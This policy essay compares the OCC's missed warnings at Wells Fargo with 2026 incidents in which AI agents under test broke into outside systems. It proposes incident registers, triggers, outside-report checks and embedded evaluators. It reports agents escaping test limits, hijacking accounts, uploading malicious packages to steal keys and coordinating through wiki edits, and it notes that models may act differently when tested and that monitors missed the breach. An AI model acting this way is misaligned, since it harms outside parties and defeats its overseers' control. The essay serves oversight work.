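The team finished its annual plans 6 to 18 months before the work, so it had to delay acting even on signals it took seriously. The meeting about the 700 cases came early enough to influence the plan for fiscal year 2011. By 24 March 2010, the team had scheduled a review of the bank's whistleblower process for June 2011, which was 17 months after the meeting. The examiners then dropped the review because an examination in 2010 had covered the process.

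In the 2010 examination, examiners sampled 14 cases from every category of complaint, when the EthicsLine was receiving almost 1,800 reports a quarter. They checked whether the bank had recorded and resolved each case properly. A sample like that can show whether staff handle complaints competently, but it has almost no chance of showing that hundreds of complaints have the same cause.

The same thing happened after the Los Angeles Times articles. In February 2014 the bank's own risk committee rated sales conduct as a high-impact risk that was getting worse. The OCC team added an examination to its 2015 plan and carried it out 14 months after the second article. Yet when the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015, examiners began another examination immediately. The OCC was able to change its plan, but it did so only in response to a lawsuit, however many complaints it had received.

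### What pooling can detect

Arithmetic shows why someone should combine small counts, and also how this can mislead. Suppose that a team at a company normally has 2 incidents a quarter and this quarter has 4. If incidents arrive independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. The chance of seeing 4 or more when the average is 2 is

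1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2 + 2³/6) ≈ 0.14.

A team that averages 2 incidents a quarter will have 4 or more about one time in seven through luck alone, so its manager would be right not to worry about one such quarter. But if ten of these teams each have 4 incidents in the same quarter, they have 40 in total when 20 were expected. By the same calculation, the chance of a total that high through luck is about 5 in 100,000. All ten managers can therefore be mistaken in thinking that nothing is wrong, even though each drew a sensible conclusion from their own team's figures.

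This depends on two assumptions, and both are doubtful in practice. The first is that the company knows the normal rate. If that rate is 3 incidents per team instead of 2, the company should expect 30, and a total of 40 or more has a chance of about 5%, which is reason to investigate but not proof of a problem. The second is that incidents are independent. If every fault produces four reports, 40 reports represent only 10 faults where the company would expect 5, and the chance of seeing at least that many rises to about 3%.

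Pooling can also hide a problem that affects only one team. If one of the ten teams has 10 incidents instead of 2, and the other nine have their usual 18 in total, the company's total is 28 instead of the expected 20. Chance alone produces a total that high in about one calendar quarter in twenty, even though 10 incidents in that one team is as unlikely as 40 across all ten. An overseer therefore needs each team's count as well as the total.

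The EthicsLine reports already combined complaints from across Wells Fargo, but the examiners did not know what number would be normal. To find out how many such complaints a bank of that size would have if its sales practices were sound, they needed to ask other banks.

### Small failures at AI developers in 2026

AI developers faced their own version of the problem in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), an internal team saw agents breaking the test's rules around the end of May, including by reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff investigated and decided that they did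 not need to stop the evaluation.

Engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response.

This resembles what happened at the bank, though the delay was about two months instead of five years. People with direct access saw the evidence, judged each piece on its own and carried on. The remedy depends on whether the staff on call in June knew about the sightings in May. If they did not, a shared record would have helped. If they did, they needed something more like a rule that a second sighting of the same behaviour stops the test until someone senior has reviewed both.

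Other developers then searched their own records. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that nobody had discovered or disclosed these incidents at other firms before OpenAI's announcement.

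Four incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 35,000. A spot check of the usual size, such as 1,000 transcripts chosen at random, would have had less than a 3% chance of finding even one. A search of all the transcripts found them within weeks, but by then Anthropic knew what to look for. Since the count rose from three to four, it is safer to treat four as a minimum.

A broader count includes far more such cases. In September, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) pointed to an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. Most had caused no known harm in the real world. Nobody can give each episode the attention that OpenAI's engineers gave the Hugging Face breach, so developers will have to sort and count them, and how they do this will determine which patterns they see.

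One company's count will also be incomplete, however careful it is. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, examined the OpenAI incident with the help of an outside investigation by the evaluation group METR. The panel noted in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

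### What the law makes developers report

Existing reporting laws were not written to collect small failures. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois, which cover incident reporting, and the European Union has its own rules. Most of these laws base reporting on how much harm a single event caused or could have caused.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, is the clearest example. It requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from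 one incident.

California officials said the breach of Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, SB 53, called its narrow scope a mistake. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

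New York's law follows California's in many respects but gives developers only 72 hours to report. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about Hugging Face, but GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident or require developers to share what they learn with one another.

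So severity thresholds do filter out small failures, and California's was high enough to exclude even an intrusion into another company. No fake account at Wells Fargo would have met such a threshold either, since the refunds averaged around $32. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide for themselves how, when and what to report about everything below the thresholds. The White House Accord does not change this. It gives each company its own auditor but provides no place to combine the auditors' findings.

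Thresholds make sense because officials can read only so many reports. GovAI would nevertheless extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use. Near misses matter mainly when there are many of them. GovAI also recommends trial "safe harbour" arrangements to protect companies that report early and candidly. Without such protection, a developer that looks hard for its own failures will appear worse than one that doesn't look.

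Matias and Zhang also want to collect incidents from outside the big developers. By early 2026, they write, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and activity on models that people run on their own computers will not appear in a frontier developer's logs. A register limited to six companies would miss these, but it would still be a reasonable start because those companies have the logs, the staff and the most capable models.

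### Comparing one developer with another

A horizontal review across several firms is the most direct way to find out what is normal. In its 2011 review of unfair and deceptive practices, the OCC planned to examine complaints for trends, patterns and signs of a wider problem, but the letter Wells Fargo eventually received contained no conclusions about any of these. After the scandal, the OCC began reviewing sales practices across the large banks and gave examiners written instructions on what to look for. The reviewers thought such instructions might have helped the Wells Fargo team act sooner.

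An AI overseer could make the same kind of comparison between models. Suppose it gave the same tasks to one model from each of five developers and counted how often each model cheated. A cheating rate of 8% would be hard to interpret on its own. If the other four models cheated in 5% to 10% of runs, it would look ordinary, but if they all stayed below 1%, the overseer would have reason to ask the developer for an explanation. The overseer should record a rate for each model rather than each developer, because two models from the same developer may behave quite differently.

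The examiners at Wells Fargo had no such comparison. If they had known the rate of sales complaints at four other big banks in 2010, they could have used it to judge the explanation they were given.

Cheating rates of this kind would describe behaviour only in scenarios that the overseer chose. A model that often cheats in those scenarios may cheat much less, or more, in ordinary use. Developers could also train their models on similar scenarios, which may improve the scores without changing the models' underlying tendency to cheat. The overseer could reduce this problem by keeping some scenarios secret and changing them regularly. It could also ask developers for figures from actual use.

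### A register with a trigger

Nobody has yet built a system to add up AI incidents in time, which the OCC failed to do with complaints about Wells Fargo. The evidence from the bank and from 2026 suggests what such a system would need.

The first step would be a shared register where every large developer reports its incidents and near misses, including those from internal testing. A government agency could run it, or an industry body under government control. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, panel member Qinghua Lu said that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage risky systems partly through incident reporting, but that these practices may not be enough for AI agents as they become more capable and harder to monitor.

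The register's entries are useful only if staff sort them in the same way, so they would need a common classification based on what the model did, such as exceeding its permissions or misreporting its work. If they sorted by harm, the near misses would all be labelled "minor". The misfiled EthicsLine cases are a reason to have someone recheck a sample of the labels. The details developers keep also matter, and GovAI wants the rules to specify which data they must preserve and to make it easier to tell which agent did what.

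Raw incident counts would mislead because AI use is growing so quickly. If a developer's agents do three times as much work as last year and have twice as many incidents, they have become more reliable. Staff should divide incidents by a measure of use, such as hours of agent activity or the number of transcripts. Both figures must cover the same part of the developer's operations. The 30 dismissals in Los Angeles looked trivial only because examiners compared them with the whole bank.

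Better monitoring will also raise the count, even when behaviour has not changed. Reviewers could avoid this by examining a random sample of transcripts every quarter with a fixed method. Their count would not depend on how willing staff are to report. The sample would have to be enormous to catch events as rare as the four that Anthropic found, so automated searches would screen most of it and people would check the transcripts flagged.

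Finally, the overseer would set in advance a rate that triggers an investigation, whether or not anyone thinks one is necessary. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move past a fixed level so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. A fixed level also works against complacency, which was the danger at the OCC. The investigation could start small, with examiners pulling 50 cases and looking for a common cause within a few weeks. The annual plan would have to leave some examiners' time unassigned for this, and anyone who wanted to cancel an investigation would have to give reasons in writing.

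The OCC's reforms only partly solve this problem. Since 2018 its examiners have had to analyse complaints and whistleblower cases at least once a year, and planners must reconsider any work that an earlier team cancelled or postponed. An annual review would have been a great improvement at Wells Fargo, but at OpenAI the first sightings and the breach were only about two months apart. An AI overseer would therefore need to check the figures monthly or have software check them continuously.

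### The problem of false alarms

The obvious objection is that a system like this would produce too many false alarms. Developers already have tens of thousands of episodes to investigate, most of them apparently harmless. If examiners investigate every cluster, they will waste engineers' time, and after a dozen investigations that find nothing, people will stop taking them seriously. PwC has complained that bank examiners give trivial and serious faults equal weight, which suggests that this problem can arise even with far fewer reports.

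Pooling the teams' figures answers part of this objection. If a company investigated whenever any one of the ten teams reached twice its usual number of incidents, it would investigate in almost four quarters out of five even if nothing were wrong. If it instead investigated when the total reached 32, against an expected 20, chance alone would trigger an investigation in fewer than one quarter in a hundred. The pooled trigger would still catch a real doubling of the rate about nine times in ten. With a similarly low false alarm rate, a trigger for a single team would catch a doubling in that team's incidents only about one time in nine.

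AI incidents will not meet this calculation's assumption of independence, because thousands of copies of one model share the same faults. A single change to the model or to a test environment can produce a burst of nearly identical incidents, so the trigger would go off more often than the calculation predicts. The register's staff could group incidents that have the same apparent cause before counting them, or base the trigger on how much the figures have varied in the past instead of on a formula. Neither method will work well in the first year, when there is little past data, so an overseer should expect a fair number of investigations that find nothing during that year and keep each one small.

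A harder version of the objection applies whatever trigger is chosen. The worst failure may have no small failures before it, or only ones that no classification would pick up. Counting helps with faults that repeat, but for others an overseer needs different tools, such as tests of what a model is capable of doing.

People could test whether a register would work using records that already exist. Several developers would take their logs from the first half of 2026 and have reviewers classify the incidents without knowing which later proved important. The reviewers would then apply a trigger fixed in advance and record how many weeks before the July audit it would have gone off at OpenAI, and how many false alarms it would have raised. The OCC could run the same test on banks by comparing Wells Fargo's staff complaints in 2009 and 2010 with those at other large banks. If Wells Fargo stood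 well above them, a simple comparison would have exposed the problem five years early. If it did not, either the other banks had similar problems or the complaint figures were a less clear warning than they now appear.

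## Should reports from outsiders count as evidence?

An incident register contains only what a company's staff notice and record. The OCC also heard about problems at Wells Fargo from bank employees who wrote to it directly and from reporters at the Los Angeles Times. Its officials mostly asked whether these reports were reliable enough to act on. They could have examined some accounts without first deciding who was telling the truth.

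### What reached the OCC

The 14 whistleblower cases about Wells Fargo's sales practices reached the large-bank division through the OCC's Customer Assistance Group, which deals with the public. They came in about once every four months from 2012 to 2016, and one examiner could have read them all in a day. Some probably arrived after the city of Los Angeles sued in May 2015, since the publicity would have encouraged people to write, so examiners may have had only a handful in the years that mattered most. The division left eight of the cases undocumented, so nobody can now tell whether anyone looked into them.

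The OCC reviewers found that the intake unit had done its job well, but the lawyers and examiners then kept their records of each case in separate systems. Only the intake unit's system listed every case, and it didn't record how each one ended. An examiner therefore had no single place to check whether earlier tips about a bank had proved true.

The OCC passed many customer complaints to the CFPB but kept the whistleblower cases, because it regarded those as matters of safety and soundness. The two agencies could therefore hold separate reports about the same account, one from the customer who had never asked for it and the other from the employee who knew why it existed. The reviewers suggested that the OCC re-examine how it worked with the CFPB on whistleblowers.

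The Los Angeles Times published its two articles in October and December 2013, and the examination team could not show when it learned of the first one. Officials told the Treasury OIG auditors that similar articles about banks appear often, that the press often lacks some of the facts, and that the OCC seldom changes course because of press allegations.

The articles influenced the team's plan for fiscal year 2015, which mentioned the "negative press in Los Angeles" and made sales conduct a main objective. But the examiners did not examine the bank any more closely than before. In January 2014, after both articles had appeared, the OCC sent the bank the results of its 2013 examination of unfair and deceptive practices. The letter required no corrections and stated that the examiners had not tested any of the staff's allegations. When the examiners returned in February 2015, the one reviewing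 complaints met with managers, asked clarifying questions and mostly wrote down the changes the managers proposed.

### How the OCC repaired its process

In September 2016 the OCC gave whistleblowers a separate queue on its telephone line, and staff began taking down the details instead of sending callers to an online form. Since May 2017 a single office has recorded each case and tracked it until it is resolved. The units involved have 30 days to close a case, and officials told the auditors they usually meet that deadline. Analysts also review each month how colleagues labelled written complaints, looking for trends and outliers.

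The 30-day limit should stop cases from disappearing, but it is too short to trace a fault across thousands of branches. The deadline also gives the unit a reason to settle the individual grievance and close the file. Examiners made much the same mistake with their small sample of EthicsLine cases in 2010. The yearly analysis of complaints and whistleblower cases is therefore the more important of the two changes, but the auditors did not test whether it finds misconduct any sooner.

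### Reasons to be careful, and what a check would have cost

The officials had a point about the press. Journalists depend on people who are willing to talk to them, and most critical articles about a large bank do not lead to anything like Wells Fargo's $3 billion settlement.

Employees who complain may have lost a promotion or their job. Wells Fargo bankers dismissed for faking accounts were largely right to blame the sales targets, but an examiner could reasonably have discounted their story because they had an obvious motive to tell it. AI companies will also have motives for reporting one another, since each would like to see its rivals scrutinised, and a security firm that reports a weakness may hope to sell the fix.

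Confidentiality is harder to deal with. If a teller complains about an account and an examiner asks the branch manager about it a week later, the manager may guess who complained. Someone at an AI developer might hand over trade secrets or a working method of attack, which the overseer would then have to keep safe.

These are good reasons not to publish a report or penalise a company because of it, but they are much weaker reasons not to check it. The bank eventually estimated that 3.5 million of 165 million accounts, or about 2%, might be unauthorised. If that is roughly right, examiners who picked 100 accounts at random and asked the customers whether they had wanted them would have had about an 88% chance of finding at least one fake, and almost a 99% chance with 200 accounts. Choosing accounts from the Los Angeles branches, where the newspaper had found the problem, would probably have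 improved the odds.

The examiners would have had to use contact details recorded before each account was opened, because some staff had changed customers' details to avoid discovery. One unwanted account might have been an honest mistake, but it would have given the examiners an actual case to investigate. A sample from several branches would have hidden which branch the complaint was about.

### How much one report should change an estimate

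An overseer who neither believes nor dismisses a report outright can use Bayes' rule to work out how much it should change the odds that a fault exists. The overseer multiplies the odds from before the report by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report would be if the fault existed than if it did not.

Suppose that the overseer thinks there is a 5% chance of a systemic fault, which is odds of 1 to 19, and that a certain kind of report is three times likelier if the fault exists. After one report the odds are 3 to 19, and the probability is

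3 ÷ (3 + 19) ≈ 14%.

Three independent reports multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The odds become 27 to 19, and the probability rises to about 59%. But if three newspapers repeat one former employee's account, the overseer has only one report, and the probability remains 14%.

With a 14% chance of a systemic fault, the company is probably innocent, but a check may still be worth making. Suppose the check would detect a systemic fault four times out of five, and catching the fault early would save 20 times what the check costs. Ignoring the cost of false alarms, the check then pays for itself whenever the chance of a fault is above about 6%. The report raised the chance from below that threshold to 14%, which makes the check worth about twice its cost.

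The result of the check is then much stronger evidence than the report was. If the check raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing is wrong, a positive result raises the probability from 14% to about 72%. A clean result lowers it to about 3%, which is less than it was before anyone complained. A company that has done nothing wrong may therefore benefit from a check, even one prompted by a hostile source.

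An outsider's motives affect the likelihood ratio in this calculation. If a rival would complain whether or not there was a fault, the complaint is almost no evidence, and its ratio is close to 1. A hard-to-forge document enclosed with the complaint should get its own, higher ratio.

The starting figure also depends on the company. American Banker's *‘Solid reputation’* reports that in 2011 the Federal Reserve took action against Wells Fargo over allegations that a subsidiary's employees falsified information in mortgage applications. An overseer who knew that should probably have started with a figure above the average for large banks.

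Outside reports are rarely fully independent of one another. American Banker credits the Los Angeles Times's reporting with prompting the city's lawsuit against Wells Fargo in May 2015, so the suit partly repeated evidence the OCC had already seen. The city's lawyers had also built their own case, so an overseer should have given the suit more weight than another article but less than an entirely separate discovery.

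The ratio of 3 is invented. A real overseer would estimate it from past reports by comparing how often it received each kind of report about companies that turned out to have a fault and about companies that did not. The OCC could not have done this with the Wells Fargo cases because it had kept no record of what anyone found in most of them.

### What outsiders found out about OpenAI's agents

In September 2026 Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May, before they broke into the company in July. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, describes how the agents took over two users' accounts and sent unusually formatted files to the company's servers, apparently to look for a way in.

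OpenAI replied that its August incident report had disclosed the 13 May event. That report had described the theft of a user's credential to open a biology-related file, but the researchers said the probing appeared to go further. Neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing was part of the July attack. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks OpenAI could have prevented the later breach if it had noticed the probing at the time. That is less certain, because OpenAI's staff noticed other warning signs in May and June but let the tests continue.

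Wiedermann-Moeller also favours a pause in AI development, but this possible motive matters little here because other people could inspect the evidence. A researcher at the security company SentinelOne and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, both reviewed it and agreed that the activity matched that of OpenAI's agents. This makes a mistake less likely, but an overseer should not count three separate discoveries, because all three people relied on the same traces.

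Two other cases came from different servers. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes more than 15,000 edits that agents made to DseWiki, a German programming site, apparently to coordinate with one another. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) examined hundreds of malicious packages that agents had uploaded to RubyGems, a public library of code. The agents had tried to steal users' access keys through a previously unreported flaw, and the researchers do not know whether the agents succeeded. Fortune (2026) reported that the Nightingale group had found traces of the agents on a dozen more websites.

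In two of the three main cases, someone outside OpenAI had noticed trouble months before anyone publicly connected it to the company:

| Activity in 2026 | First sign noticed outside OpenAI | Public link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages on RubyGems, 11 May | The site's security team announced an attack on 12 May | 11 September |
| Probing of Hugging Face, from 13 May | Wiedermann-Moeller found the traces in September | Mid-September |
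| Edits to DseWiki, May and June | A moderator began deleting pages in June | Early September |

The RubyGems announcement came more than two weeks before OpenAI's own team saw agents breaking the rules of their test. Willison (2026) points out in a blog post that many of the packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address. An overseer who read the announcement could have asked every large developer to search its logs for traffic to RubyGems on 11 May. The overseer would only have needed to think that an AI company might be responsible and that this was easy to check.

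Kitts and colleagues write that OpenAI had not told RubyGems about its role in the attack before they published. Willison thinks OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own records or found it and kept quiet. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of the attack only from the Nightingale group, which favours the first explanation. An overseer would need to know which is true, because better logs would fix a failure to find the attack, while a duty to notify victims would fix a failure to disclose it.

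These cases are not fully independent either. Three of the four people who investigated the wiki also wrote the RubyGems report, and they attribute the RubyGems attack to OpenAI partly because the agents used similar tricks on both sites. If they were wrong about the wiki, they would be more likely to be wrong about RubyGems. OpenAI has since confirmed that the wiki agents were its own, which strengthens both reports.

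Claims from unnamed insiders are harder for the public to judge. Gizmodo relays a Reuters report, based on four anonymous sources, that some OpenAI researchers knew about the wiki and wanted to investigate, but that colleagues, including some in the legal department, suppressed their efforts. OpenAI called the claims about its legal team false. The outside researchers say server logs show that OpenAI employees visited the wiki repeatedly, but the logs don't show what those employees understood. An overseer with a bank examiner's powers could settle much of this by reading the internal messages and interviewing the people involved.

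Public resignations can also contain claims that an examiner can check. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. This drew less attention than his general complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised in 2023 to dedicate a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to the team's work. An examiner could have compared that promise with the company's usage records without having to judge its culture.

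### Who can report safely

Employees will send an overseer fewer reports if they can lose their jobs for it. The main protections written specifically for AI differ in whom they cover and what they let people report:

| Law or bill | Who it covers | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's rules for developers | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
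| The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to AI | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or a public authority; the public only under certain conditions |
| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal regulators, the attorney general, Congress or the employer |

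The California law is narrow. It would probably not have protected an engineer who noticed in May 2026 that agents were filling a German wiki with messages, because the danger was far from catastrophic and managing such risks may not have been part of the engineer's job. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime to the government, and might have covered a report of hacking. But an employee would need a lawyer to be sure, and many people in that position will say nothing.

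SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and inform directors every quarter. These rules are sensible, but Wells Fargo also had an internal line, and its board received regular reports of what staff said on it. In the EU, people can bypass the company and report anonymously to the AI Office, which oversees developers of general-purpose models and opened a channel for such reports in November 2025. The federal bill would give staff across the United States similar freedom, but they cannot count on it while Congress is at an impasse over AI.

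People outside the companies mainly need somewhere to send what they find. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. But the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold, so strange edits reported by a wiki moderator certainly would have too. None of the four commitments in the White House Accord sets up a channel for outside reports.

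### Choosing which reports to check

An overseer of AI developers would receive far more than 14 reports. Length and fluency are poor guides to a report's merit because a language model can now write a convincing complaint in seconds. Staff should prioritize reports that name something they can check, such as a date, a server or a file, and those that would matter most if true. They can consider the source's motives later, when they interpret the results.

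Before adding reports together, staff should trace each one to its origin, so that ten articles about one blog post count as one report. They should choose for themselves which records to pull, and do so before asking managers for an explanation. If a check could expose an employee, they can ask several developers the same question or include the disputed records in a larger sample. They should also record every outcome and keep closed cases searchable, so that anyone who receives a second report of the same problem can find the first.

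The overseer should check a small random sample of the lowest-ranked reports in the same way as the top-ranked ones. If both groups prove true about equally often, the ranking is useless. The OCC could try this on old cases by mixing the Wells Fargo tips with tips about other large banks from the same years, removing the banks' names, and asking examiners who had not worked on any of those banks to rank the tips. If the Wells Fargo tips ended up in the middle, better filing alone would not have prevented the examiners' failure.

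To test whether outside reports are useful evidence about AI developers, someone could collect 100 public reports of unexplained automated attacks on websites and code libraries from May to August 2026 and ask each large developer to search its logs for them. If none of the attacks were traced to a developer's agents, routine searches would probably waste engineers' time. If even five were, developers should have to answer such requests within days.

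## How far can an auditor rely on what the company says?

If an overseer asks a developer to search its logs, the developer decides how thoroughly to search and what to report. The OCC's examiners depended on Wells Fargo in much the same way. They asked managers about the complaints, read the bank's procedures and relied on assessments that the bank had made or paid for. The OCC reviewers' first criticism was that examiners had studied the bank's processes more closely than the results of those processes.

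### What the examiners accepted

At the meeting in January 2010, Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the Community Bank, gave the examiners two reasons not to worry about the 700 cases. She said that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, and that the branches capped incentive pay at 10% to 20% of total cash compensation to keep motivation in check. The reviewers found no evidence that the examiners then asked the bank for an analysis of the risks or looked for the cause themselves.

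The examiners could have checked both explanations. If the culture alone produced the complaints, staff should have complained unusually often about every subject, not only sales. The examiners could easily have confirmed the cap from the pay plan, but it would have been little evidence against fraud, because an employee may fake accounts to keep a job as well as to earn a bonus.

By the end of September 2010, the examiners had themselves attributed the complaints to the incentives for cross-selling. They also noted that they knew of no assessment of the risks in the bank's goal of eight products per household. They had a better explanation than the one Tolstedt gave them, but they tested neither.

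Two later examinations followed the same pattern. In 2013 the examiners dropped the transaction testing they had planned. Their letter to the bank contained no MRA, so a manager could easily have read it as a clean result. In February 2015, despite the open MRA, an examiner rated complaint handling satisfactory after little more than a meeting with managers. Managers can nearly always describe a process, so that review was unlikely to reach any other conclusion.

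The examiners also relied on other people's assessments. In 2010 they noted that PricewaterhouseCoopers had audited the EthicsLine two years earlier and found no material weaknesses. They based a 2012 review of pay governance mainly on interviews with management, the conclusions of the bank's internal auditors and earlier work by the Federal Reserve. In 2015 the OCC found that the internal auditors had missed the sales problem altogether.

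### When managers mislead

In its February 2020 settlement, Wells Fargo admitted that certain leaders of the Community Bank had impeded the OCC's examinations in February and May 2015. According to the Treasury OIG, they gave examiners information that played down both the pressure to sell and the size of the problem. The OCC's charges against former executives, brought a month before the settlement, went further and accused one of them of actively obstructing examinations. When it brought those charges, the OCC also announced settlements with the former chief executive and other senior managers.

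Tolstedt later pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, and in 2023 a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. The offence concerned a May 2015 memo that omitted how many employees had been fired or had resigned over sales misconduct. A penalty imposed eight years after the offence is a weak deterrent, and it came too late to help the examiners.

The bank's admission covers only 2015. In the five years before that, the examiners checked so little that a manager who sincerely believed in the bank's culture could have misled them as effectively as one who lied. An auditor who guards only against lies will miss sincere but mistaken assurances, which are a more ordinary danger.

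Private evaluators of AI developers have less legal protection against lies than bank examiners do. Obstructing a bank examination is a federal crime. California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it may not cover a casual answer in an interview with an evaluator. A contract could provide some of the missing protection by requiring a named manager to put important answers in writing and sign them.

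### What a sample of 14 can show

In 2010, an OCC examiner read 14 EthicsLine referrals and found nothing wrong with how the bank had closed them. The examiner chose them by judgement, so the arithmetic below, which assumes a random sample, only illustrates how much an examiner can learn from 14 cases.

If a share *p* of all cases has some fault, and the examiner recognises every fault, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains no faulty case is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% of cases have the fault and the examiner samples 14, the chance of missing it is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%.

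| Share of cases with the fault | Chance that 14 cases miss it | Cases needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 29 |
| 5% | 49% | 59 |
| 1% | 87% | 299 |

A sample of 14 cases with no faults cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, a fault rate as high as 19%. Wells Fargo could have mishandled 10% of its EthicsLine reports, almost 180 in a single quarter, and there would still have been nearly a one-in-four chance that a sample of 14 showed no faults.

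A bigger sample would not have been enough. Someone who reads only the bank's file can spot a missing document but will rarely notice that the bank's investigator cleared the wrong person. If reading the file reveals only half of the faults, a fault present in 5% of cases is visible in just 2.5%, and the examiner needs 119 cases instead of 59. If it reveals none of them, no sample is large enough, and the examiner has to compare the file with something the bank did not write, such as the customer's description of what happened.

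### Ways to audit an AI developer

Outside evaluators have tried several methods on AI developers, and each requires them to take something different on trust. The lightest method is to review the developer's own risk report. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its models in 2025, it drew on existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A reviewer can find weak reasoning or ask for missing evidence. But the developer supplies nearly all the facts, so the method works only if its staff are candid and know what is going on.

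Evaluators can also run their own tests, which let them observe a model's behaviour directly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chains of thought" in which a model reasons before it acts. However, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

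Tests of a finished model also come too late for some problems. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the breach of Hugging Face, which originated much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company monitors it everywhere it runs.

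Inspecting logs and incident records comes closest to transaction testing, because it shows what a model did outside any arranged demonstration. But an auditor needs to know what the records leave out. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chains of thought. It conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that these monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the breach, so an auditor who read every alert from them would have seen no sign of the breach.

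An evaluator can learn things from interviews that logs don't record, such as why an engineer let a test continue. But interviews are also the method that failed at Wells Fargo. They work best after the evaluator has read the records and can ask about a particular alert on a particular day.

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A compliance audit can easily become only a check that the promised policies exist, as the OCC's follow-up on complaints at Wells Fargo did.

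### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei cited supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then made a similar pledge.

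Both companies have started, on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the access falls short of Altman's pledge, because OpenAI decides what each assessment needs. The two arrangements with the clearest published terms compare as follows:

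| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Selected models and training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Publication | METR publishes its conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them | Two public reports, including the questions Apollo could not assess |
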